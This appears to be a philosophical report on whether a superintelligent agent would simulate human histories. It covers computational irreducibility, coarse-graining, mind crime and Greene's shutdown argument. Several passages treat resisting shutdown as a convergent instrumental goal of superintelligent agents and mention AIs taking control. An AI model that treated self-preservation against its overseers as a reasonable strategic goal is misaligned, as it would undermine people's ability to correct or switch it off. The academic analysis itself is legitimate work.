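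General theory can also replace a survey. In 1930, the biologist Ronald Fisher explained why so many species have about equal numbers of males and females. When males are scarce, each has more offspring on average than each female, so parents who tend to have sons get more grandchildren and males become more common. An agent that understands this can predict the usual ratio, and roughly when to expect exceptions, without simulating a thousand planets. If Bostrom's convergence thesis is right, the agent can also expect most superintelligent rivals with ambitious goals to want resources and resist being switched off, whatever history produced them. It would need simulated histories mainly to estimate what the theory doesn't predict, such as how common these rivals are and what they ultimately want.

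The agent could instead look at real planets. Observation doesn't depend on a model of how life and societies develop, and the agent could use it to learn how common oceans or living things are, which it can't learn from simulating human history. But observation is slow. Light from the nearest star beyond the Sun takes more than four years to reach us, which would feel like more than four million years to a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours. Observation might also miss the civilisations that matter most, since a dangerous rival might hide. And if civilisations are very rare, there may be none close enough to see. An agent would probably use both methods, taking the starting conditions from telescopes and simulating what telescopes can't show.

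### Is there always a shortcut?

Tallinn suggests that in a computable universe, even a superintelligence "might have no choice but to run simulations" to predict and plan. But in the same talk he points out that we can use Kepler's laws to predict the motion of planets without tracking their atoms, because nearly all the atoms' movements cancel out. So his suggestion is plausible only for things that can't be predicted with similarly simple laws.

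The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its result much faster than by going through every step. His main examples are *cellular automata*, grids of squares like the Game of Life. In the simplest ones, each row of squares depends only on the row before it.

In Rule 90, one of these automata, a square is on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on in the previous row. If you start with a single square on, working out the millionth row step by step takes about a trillion updates. But you can find how many squares are on in that row by writing a million in binary, counting the ones, and doubling 1 that many times. There are seven ones, so 128 squares are on.

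In Rule 30, a square is on if its left neighbour was on and both the square itself and its right neighbour were off, or if its left neighbour was off and at least one of the other two was on. The pattern looks random, and nobody knows of a comparable shortcut. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered a prize for settling whether computing the $n$th square in the middle column takes at least about $n$ steps of work. Running the automaton takes about $n^2$ steps.

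### What mathematicians have proved

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, define a process as irreducible if every program that can compute its $n$th state for all $n$ has to produce, in order, something close to each of the earlier states. "Close" means that another program can convert it into the real state in much less time than an average step takes. They thought it too strict to require exactly the same states, because a program could go through slightly different ones and correct the result at the end. They proved that no program can compute the $n$th state of an irreducible process faster than an efficient simulation, apart from a constant factor.

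However, they did not prove that any particular process is irreducible. They list Rule 30, the $n$th prime number and even the powers of 2 written in decimal as candidates, and leave the proofs as an open problem. The definition also ignores constant factors, so a process could count as irreducible even if there were a method a million times faster, which would be very useful to an agent. It applies to programs that work for every $n$. For one particular question, there is always a fast program that prints the answer, but the agent has to find the answer before it can write that program.

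Zwirn and Delahaye also prove a version of the result that no method can greatly speed up every program, but this doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular processes, such as riots.

Most other results are about *parallel* computing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. One processor needs 1,023 additions to add up 1,024 numbers, but 512 processors can add them in pairs and finish in ten rounds. Some problems seem impossible to divide up like this. Among the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, the hardest to divide up are called *P-complete*. As *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* explains, a fast parallel method for any P-complete problem would give one for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. Computer scientists widely believe that this is impossible, but *On Principles of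 Emergent Organization* (2023) notes that nobody has proved it.

According to *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009), Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting another automaton, Rule 110, is P-complete. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves the same for two simple fluid models, in which particles hop around a grid and collide, and lists similar results for models of sandpiles and magnets.

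If human history resembles these systems, an agent can't save much time by simulating each century on a different processor, because each century depends on how the previous one ended. But it can run each history in a survey on a different processor, since the histories don't affect one another. These results therefore limit how soon the agent can finish simulating one long history, but have much less bearing on how many histories it can run.

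The ability to carry out any computation doesn't by itself make an automaton's near future hard to predict, because some automata with this ability, described in *The Mirage of Universality in Cellular Automata* (2021), compute only inefficiently. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far in claiming that predicting Rule 110 requires going through every step because Rule 110 can carry out any computation. P-completeness doesn't rule out large shortcuts either. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* describes P-complete automata that imitate a computer very slowly, for instance by taking a million steps to do what the computer does in a thousand. For starting patterns that encode the computer, you could run the computer directly and skip nearly all the steps.

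Small changes to a rule can also change how hard its results are to predict. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies automata in which each square adopts the majority state around it and, once on, stays on. On a two-dimensional grid, fast parallel prediction is possible when the majority is taken over only the nearest neighbours, but the problem becomes P-complete when slightly more distant squares are included. In one dimension, prediction remains easy. If such a small difference matters for squares on a grid, we can't assume that a society of people is easy to predict, or that it is hard.

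*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) argues that organisms are necessarily irreducible. But its theorem that no way of predicting an irreducible system is faster than running it follows directly from its definition of irreducibility, so the theorem gives no evidence that any organism fits that definition. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) also mentions earlier work suggesting that whether a problem is irreducible depends on how we represent it, in which case there may be no single answer.

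### Irreducible details, predictable patterns

An agent rarely needs every detail, and a process that is hard to predict exactly may be easy to predict roughly. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, tested this on the 256 simplest cellular automata. They grouped squares into blocks, replaced each block with a single square that kept only part of its information, and looked for a rule that would predict these new squares correctly forever. They found one for 240 of the 256.

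One success was Rule 146, whose patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided it into blocks of three squares and recorded only whether all three were on. These blocks follow a very simple rule, in which a block is on only if it and both its neighbours were on at the previous step. The coarse version has a third as many squares and needs a third as many steps, so it takes a ninth of the work. You can even work out a later row without running the steps in between, because any solid stretch of blocks shrinks by one block at each end per step. Two starting rows can differ in ways that spread through the whole pattern and still give the same blocks. Similarly, two simulated towns can differ in details such as who their bakers are and still have the same riots.

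Some of the 240 successes would be of little use. With blocks of six squares, for instance, the best simplification of Rule 110 they report merges just two of the 64 possible patterns. Rule 30 was among the 16 failures, though they suspect they lacked the computing power to find a coarse version. They also accepted any simplification that worked, whereas an agent has a particular question in mind, and knowing that all-black blocks are predictable doesn't help much if the question is about the white ones.

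Israeli and Goldenfeld had already stated the main conclusion in an earlier letter, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, which says that processes can be irreducible in detail and still predictable at a coarser level. This seems the most likely situation for history too, though nobody has proved either part for human societies. Tallinn may be right that even a superintelligence would have to simulate to predict, but it might only have to simulate a million districts instead of 100 billion brains.

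### More runs of the same mistake

The figure of 10,000 runs assumes the model is right. Suppose the true chance of an outcome is 1%, but flaws in the model typically shift its answer by half a percentage point. The table shows the typical error in the agent's estimate, in percentage points.

| Runs | Error from chance alone | Error including the model's flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
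| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

After 10,000 runs of one model, the agent gains practically nothing from running it again. It would do better to run 100 different models 100 times each, because the differences between their results would show how much the answer depends on the models' assumptions. But this comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

Adding detail may reduce the model's error, but it also adds possible sources of error. If the simulated neurons make everyone slightly too aggressive, all 10,000 histories will have too many wars. The agent could check a model of its own species against its own history, but it has no such check for species it has never met, which are the ones it would most like to know about.

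### Other uses for the same computer

Each run also uses computing power that the agent could use for something else, such as designing better computers, and each teaches it less than the one before. Suppose the resources the agent wastes grow with the square of the survey's error, so that an error of one percentage point wastes a million units and an error of two points wastes four million. If the true figure is about 1%, the 101st run saves about 9,800 units on average, the 1,001st about 99, and the 10,001st about one. If a run uses one unit, the agent should stop at about 10,000 runs. If each run used a hundredth as much, it should do only ten times as many. A run, like the scout's report on a hostile neighbour, has no value if its result can't change what the agent does.

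Bostrom would reply that a posthuman civilisation could run a huge number of simulations with a tiny fraction of its resources. A millionth of the planet-sized computer's power for one year would be enough to simulate about two million detailed human histories, even at the higher corrected figure. This shows that an agent could run the simulations, but not that it would want to.

A better version of the reply is that an agent with vast resources also has more to gain from using them well. If the planet-sized computer runs for a billion years, a survey of 10,000 human histories takes up less than one part in $10^{17}$ of its total work. The survey would be worth doing if it improved the agent's use of the computer by even that much, so the computing power required is hardly an objection for an agent like this.

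This objection is more serious early on, when the agent has only a few data centres and can't wait half a million years for an answer. It is also more serious if the survey has to include the evolution of life or simulated superintelligences. And even an agent with computing power to spare has no reason to run a detailed simulation after a coarse one has settled the question. The case for detailed runs therefore depends more on whether coarse models miss something that would change the agent's decisions than on how much computing power it can get.

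### Would a cheap model contain anyone?

A model that tracks the grain and soldiers in a million districts almost certainly contains no conscious people, since nothing in it works like a mind. The same is true of a simulated household that follows a few rules about where to plant maize. Bostrom assumes that copying the brain's computations down to individual synapses would be enough for consciousness. He doesn't claim that so much detail is necessary, so a less detailed simulation of a person might be conscious too.

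He also considers simulations in which only some people are complete and the rest are *shadow-people*, simulated just well enough that the complete people don't notice anything suspicious. He says it isn't clear how much computing this would save, or even whether something could behave exactly like a real human without being conscious. A simulator studying history might face the same difficulty. If its question depends on how a particular general would reason about a surprise attack, an accurate model of him may have to reason much as he did, and it might then have experiences, which would matter morally.

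The agent could limit this by simulating people in detail only when their decisions are important. Suppose a history includes 100 crises, each lasting a month, and the agent simulates 1,000 leaders in full during each one. This is about 8,000 years of human experience per run, compared with 5 trillion years in Bostrom's simulation of everyone who has ever lived. Such an agent could run an enormous number of historical simulations without running any ancestor simulations, and would therefore count as uninterested in ancestor simulations in Bostrom's formula.

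## Moral and strategic reasons not to simulate

An agent that would learn something useful from simulating history might still have a stronger reason not to do it. A detailed simulation could contain people who suffer. And if the agent itself lives in a simulation, starting another might prompt whoever runs the first one to shut it down.

### Mind crime

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the term *mind crime* for harm that an AI does to conscious beings inside its own computations. For example, an AI could study human psychology by simulating people in enough detail to make them conscious, putting them through various situations, and deleting them once it had its results. It could do this without affecting anything outside its own hardware. Sotala and Gloor, who study how superintelligence might cause or prevent suffering, distinguish mind crime from the risk that a superintelligence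 builds worker programs that feel pain because pain guides behaviour efficiently.

A survey of 10,000 detailed human histories, with 100 billion people in each, would contain $10^{15}$ people. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before they grew up, and an accurate survey would have to reproduce this. It would therefore include hundreds of trillions of child deaths, as well as whatever famines and massacres the simulated histories produced.

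Ending a run would also kill everyone still alive in it. Turchin and colleagues suggest that we should allow simulations of past minds only if those minds get an afterlife when the run ends. The simulator could run this afterlife slowly to save computing power. An afterlife would avoid these deaths, but the people would still have lived through the famines.

### Which agents would care

Sotala and Gloor describe several moral views that give special weight to avoiding suffering. On one view, helping people who already exist matters more than creating new happy people. On another, no amount of happiness can make up for torture. On a third, happiness is just the absence of suffering, so creating happy people has no value in itself. An agent with any of these views would have a strong reason not to run realistic simulations of history.

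Bostrom points out that it isn't clear that creating a human race is immoral, since we tend to see great value in our own existence. An agent that adds up the good and bad in every life might decide that a simulated history is good on balance. But it could use the same computing power to simulate people who never go hungry, so it should run an accurate history only if what it learns makes up for the worse lives.

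The suffering of simulated people would not by itself stop an agent that wants only steel. The agent could know exactly how much the simulated Romans suffer and run the simulation anyway, without being wrong about the facts or about how to get steel. It might refrain if a trading partner objected, but only to protect the trade.

Bostrom suggests another way self-interest could lead such an agent to behave ethically. If nobody can be sure of living in the unsimulated world, everyone has to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps on moral grounds. Even the original civilisation would have this reason to behave well, because it couldn't know that it was the original. However, the steel agent has little idea what its simulators would reward. If it lives in a simulation and its world contains suffering people, its simulators evidently tolerate at least some simulated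 suffering.

### Why moral agreement wouldn't stop every simulation

Bostrom argues that even if all advanced civilisations came to regard detailed historical simulations as wrong, each would still need a way to enforce a ban on its members. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, adds that the ban would need nearly universal compliance, since detailed simulations would eventually require so few resources that small groups could run them.

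Saad thinks it's about 60% likely that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible, if technological progress doesn't halt in the next century. If they do, he thinks there's a 25% chance that nobody will run them on a large scale. He puts the chance of a universal human ban at about 5%, and the chance that AIs take control and choose not to run them at about 15%. These figures are his personal judgements.

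Enforcement would be much easier for a single superintelligence that had taken charge of its world. It could decide not to run the simulations and prevent anyone within its reach from running them. But it would need to know which computations contain conscious beings. Saad gives a 40% probability that, if conscious simulations become feasible, people will run them on a large scale without believing that the simulations are conscious. Even a superintelligence that cared about simulated beings could make the same mistake if its theory of consciousness were wrong.

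A superintelligence that refused to run simulations also couldn't stop civilisations beyond its reach from running them. Turchin and colleagues argue that if benevolent AIs refuse to simulate past suffering, the remaining simulations will belong to agents that are indifferent or cruel. They suggest that this might reduce the share of observers who live in simulations from 99.999% to 99.9%. The number of simulated observers for each unsimulated one would then fall from about 100,000 to about 1,000, so benevolent agents would have prevented 99% of the simulated lives. Their refusal would greatly reduce suffering but hardly change the odds that we live in a simulation.

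### Leaving out the suffering

A benevolent agent might try to get the knowledge without causing suffering. Turchin and colleagues suggest that it could switch off people's experiences during intense pain and leave them with false memories of the pain. Bostrom mentions a more extreme version, in which nobody has ever suffered and all memories of suffering are false. He calls this far-fetched and notes that you can take it seriously only while you aren't suffering.

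Switching off simulated people's experience wouldn't affect the results if they still behaved exactly as they would have in pain, but nobody knows whether that is possible. If the computation that makes a starving man join a riot also makes him feel hungry, the simulator can't remove the hunger without changing his behavior.

The simulator could instead skip the painful period and fill in what people did and remember. To do this accurately, it would need to know how starving people behave without simulating any. A simulator that already knew this might not need the detailed simulation, at least to study riots. Some of the suffering would also remain, because for the false memories to have realistic effects, a mother would have to grieve for a child whose death she never experienced.

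The agent could avoid most of this by using a coarse model and simulating only a few leaders in full, during crises. Much of their experience would still be unpleasant, but an agent that gives suffering limited weight might accept that in return for valuable knowledge.

### Greene's shutdown argument

Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, argues that running detailed simulations of our ancestors could get us killed. His argument has five steps:

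1. Suppose a civilisation is about to run a large number of ancestor simulations. It now knows that civilisations can survive long enough to do this and can want to. By Bostrom's reasoning, it should conclude that it probably lives in one itself.
2. If it does, its simulations will use its simulators' computing power. The people in them may start their own simulations, and so on. If each civilisation runs 1,000, there will be a billion simulations at the third level down.
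3. The simulators have to prevent this, and the simplest way is to shut down any simulation that starts simulating.
4. So a civilisation that starts ancestor simulations takes a real risk of destruction.
5. Destruction would be far worse than the knowledge is good, so it shouldn't start.

At step 3, the simulators could instead modify the simulation, changing its physics so that large computers don't work or its inhabitants so that they don't want to simulate anyone. Greene replies that this might ruin the simulation for research. If the simulators want to know what would have happened if a war had gone differently, they can't learn it from people whose psychology they have altered. This reply is weaker if the simulators want entertainment, but Greene thinks research is at least as likely a purpose, partly because studying alternatives takes many runs.

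A civilisation also cannot protect itself by programming its simulations to stop before they create further ones. Greene points out that doing this would give it evidence that its own simulators had done the same.

### Margaret's choice

Greene illustrates the decision with Margaret, a computer scientist who writes a program to simulate her past life millions of times, with variations. The program ends any run in which the simulated Margaret decides to use her own copy of it. Margaret has just finished the program and has to decide whether to run it. She can't tell whether she is the original Margaret or a simulated one. Greene assigns these values to the possible outcomes:

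| | She is the original | She is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She doesn't run it | 0 | 0 |

*Evidential decision theory* tells her to judge each act by how good the outcome probably is, given that she does it. Suppose the program would create a million simulated Margarets who all reach this decision, and all of them reason as the original does. If Margaret runs the program, the original presumably ran it too, so there are a million simulated Margarets and one original. The expected value of running it is

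$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}001} \times 1 + \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}001} \times (-1) \approx -0.999998$$

Not running it is worth 0, so she shouldn't run it.

*Causal decision theory* tells her to consider only what her act would bring about. Running the program can't turn her into a simulated person, because she already either is one or isn't. If she currently thinks she is simulated with probability $q$, running the program is worth

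$$(1-q) - q = 1 - 2q$$

She should therefore run it if $q$ is below one half. But $q$ depends on what she expects to do. As she becomes more confident that she'll run the program, she also becomes more confident that the original ran it. That makes it more likely, by her lights, that she is simulated and will die if she runs it. If she instead becomes more confident that she won't run it, running it starts to look safe. Greene says that some causal decision theorists, such as Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce, would conclude that their theory recommends neither option.

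Greene thinks running the program is intuitively irrational, and compares it to a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. In Egan's case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die. He also believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Paul may be confident that he isn't a psychopath, but most people think he shouldn't press it.

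### How Margaret should estimate where she is

The causal answer also depends on how Margaret works out $q$. Bostrom's argument uses what he calls a bland indifference principle. If a fraction $x$ of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no evidence about which group you belong to, you should assign probability $x$ to living in one. He compares this to a harmless genetic sequence that a known share of the population carries. Without a test, you should think you are as likely to carry it as anyone else.

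This principle doesn't determine how likely the simulations are to exist. Suppose Margaret thinks there's a 10% chance that the original would run the program. If she keeps that figure and applies Bostrom's principle, $q$ is just under 10%, and running the program is worth about 0.8. But some philosophers would also give more weight to possibilities that contain more people in her position. On that view, $q$ is about 99.999%, and running the program is worth almost −1. The result of the evidential calculation is the same either way, because it already assumes that the original ran the program.

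Another objection is that the argument undermines itself. If Margaret lives in a simulation, she may be wrong about what computers can do outside it, so she has less reason to trust the argument that she lives in one. Saad replies that we shouldn't ignore evidence merely because it has this effect. A mountaineer who notices signs of oxygen shortage has reason to doubt her thinking, including her conclusion that she is short of oxygen, but she would be foolish to dismiss the possibility.

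### Which simulations carry the risk

Margaret has to worry because the simulated Margarets face the same choice she does. But most historical simulations contain nobody in the position of a superintelligence. If a superintelligence simulates Rome in full detail and always ends the run in the year 500, nobody in those runs ever has to decide whether to simulate Rome. The superintelligence can therefore tell that it isn't in a simulation of that kind. It would still have some evidence that advanced agents run simulations, and other agents might let theirs run longer, but this evidence is much weaker than Margaret's.

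Such runs also use limited computing. Greene accepts that any advanced technology might overload a simulator's computer, but says ancestor simulations are worse because they can multiply without limit. Simulations that stop in the year 500 can't multiply, and a model of grain and soldiers in a million districts would add very little to the load.

The risk is greatest when the simulated histories continue until someone builds a superintelligence. Tallinn's search for partners requires this, as does any test that gives a new version of the agent control of a simulated world. An agent that only wants to know what kinds of rivals to expect could stop each run just before the superintelligence appears, as Miller and Turchin recommended for other reasons. Its survey then wouldn't create any agents like it, although the simulators' own runs might still include some.

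### Would simulators really shut anyone down?

Turchin and colleagues object that Greene assumes there is a level of simulation above us. Greene needs only a reasonable chance that there is one, so this isn't a serious problem for him. They also say that some civilisations would accept the risk and simulate anyway, especially in an infinite universe. If so, Greene's argument can't show that simulations are rare. But a cautious agent would then have even more reason to refrain, because it could no longer take its own caution as evidence that nobody is simulating it. Greene makes a similar point about simulators who are reckless or don't mind dying.

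A better objection from the same paper is that our simulators may be nothing like us. Margaret can infer a lot about the original Margaret from her own decision, but we might be able to infer very little about aliens from ours. Turchin and colleagues reply on Greene's behalf that aliens might still use the same decision logic as us. That seems more plausible for superintelligences than for people, if superintelligences all tend towards the best way of making decisions, but nobody has shown that they would.

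Greene also argues that we shouldn't do experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation, and most published replies concern this second argument. Slate Star Codex's *Don't Fear The Simulators* (2019) responds that simulators able to run a universe could anticipate such experiments and fake the results, and would have met the problem in many earlier simulations. It calls overloading the simulators' computer "a more serious concern", but says that by the time we need to worry about it, we'll have superintelligences to advise us. That leaves the question to the agents whose decision this report examines.

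Other critics of Greene's second argument think simulators would want to see what happens when a simulated civilisation discovers that it is simulated, perhaps because the simulators suspect that they are simulated too. They might also want to see what happens when a civilisation begins running its own simulations, which is a good reason to doubt that they would always end the run at that point. However, simulators with limited computing power would eventually have to stop the simulations from multiplying.

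### How much risk is worth taking

Greene's last step relies on what he calls the scientific-conduct premise, that it is irrational to run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us. For example, he says that if the safety review of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had found even a 0.001% chance of a giant implosion, the rewards would have had to be extreme for the research to continue.

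A superintelligence would presumably weigh the risk of being shut down against what it expects to gain. The computing power needed to survey human histories would hardly matter to an agent with a planet-sized computer. But a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would reduce what it expects to achieve by a billionth, which is a far greater loss than the computing power the survey would use. Even a very small shutdown risk could therefore rule out a survey that was only slightly useful.

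The survey might also reduce other risks. If it lowered the agent's chance of losing everything to a hostile rival by one percentage point, the agent should run it unless it also raised the chance of a shutdown by more than that. Greene's premise does not clearly favor either choice, because refraining could also lead to destruction.

The risk of being shut down is a reason not to run simulations only to the extent that running them increases that risk. Saad lists several other things that might lead simulators to end a run, including the creation of a superintelligence, too much suffering, and the simulators losing interest. Suppose an agent thinks it is 50% likely to live in a simulation, and that if it does, there's a 90% chance that its simulators will soon end the run whatever it does. Starting its own simulations can then add at most five percentage points to its risk of being shut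 down. The agent might reduce that risk by doing something interesting, though it would have to guess what interests its simulators.

### How widely each reason applies

The moral reason not to run historical simulations applies only to agents whose final goals give weight to the welfare of simulated people, or that have to deal with others who care about it. It could be decisive for an agent that thinks nothing can make up for torture, but it has no direct force for one that wants only steel or coral reefs.

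The shutdown risk, if it is real, applies to agents with very different goals. An agent that wants steel in ten years and one that wants reefs to exist for a billion years would both fail if someone switched off their world. Avoiding shutdown is therefore a convergent instrumental goal, just as gaining knowledge is, but it gives agents a reason not to simulate.

Some agents would be exceptions, such as one that wants steel only in the unsimulated world and considers simulated steel worthless. If this agent lives in a simulation, it has already failed, so it loses nothing when its simulators shut it down. In Margaret's table, the −1 becomes 0, so running the program has a positive expected value even if she is almost certainly simulated. Such an agent would act as though it lived in the unsimulated world, because its choices could get it what it wants only there.
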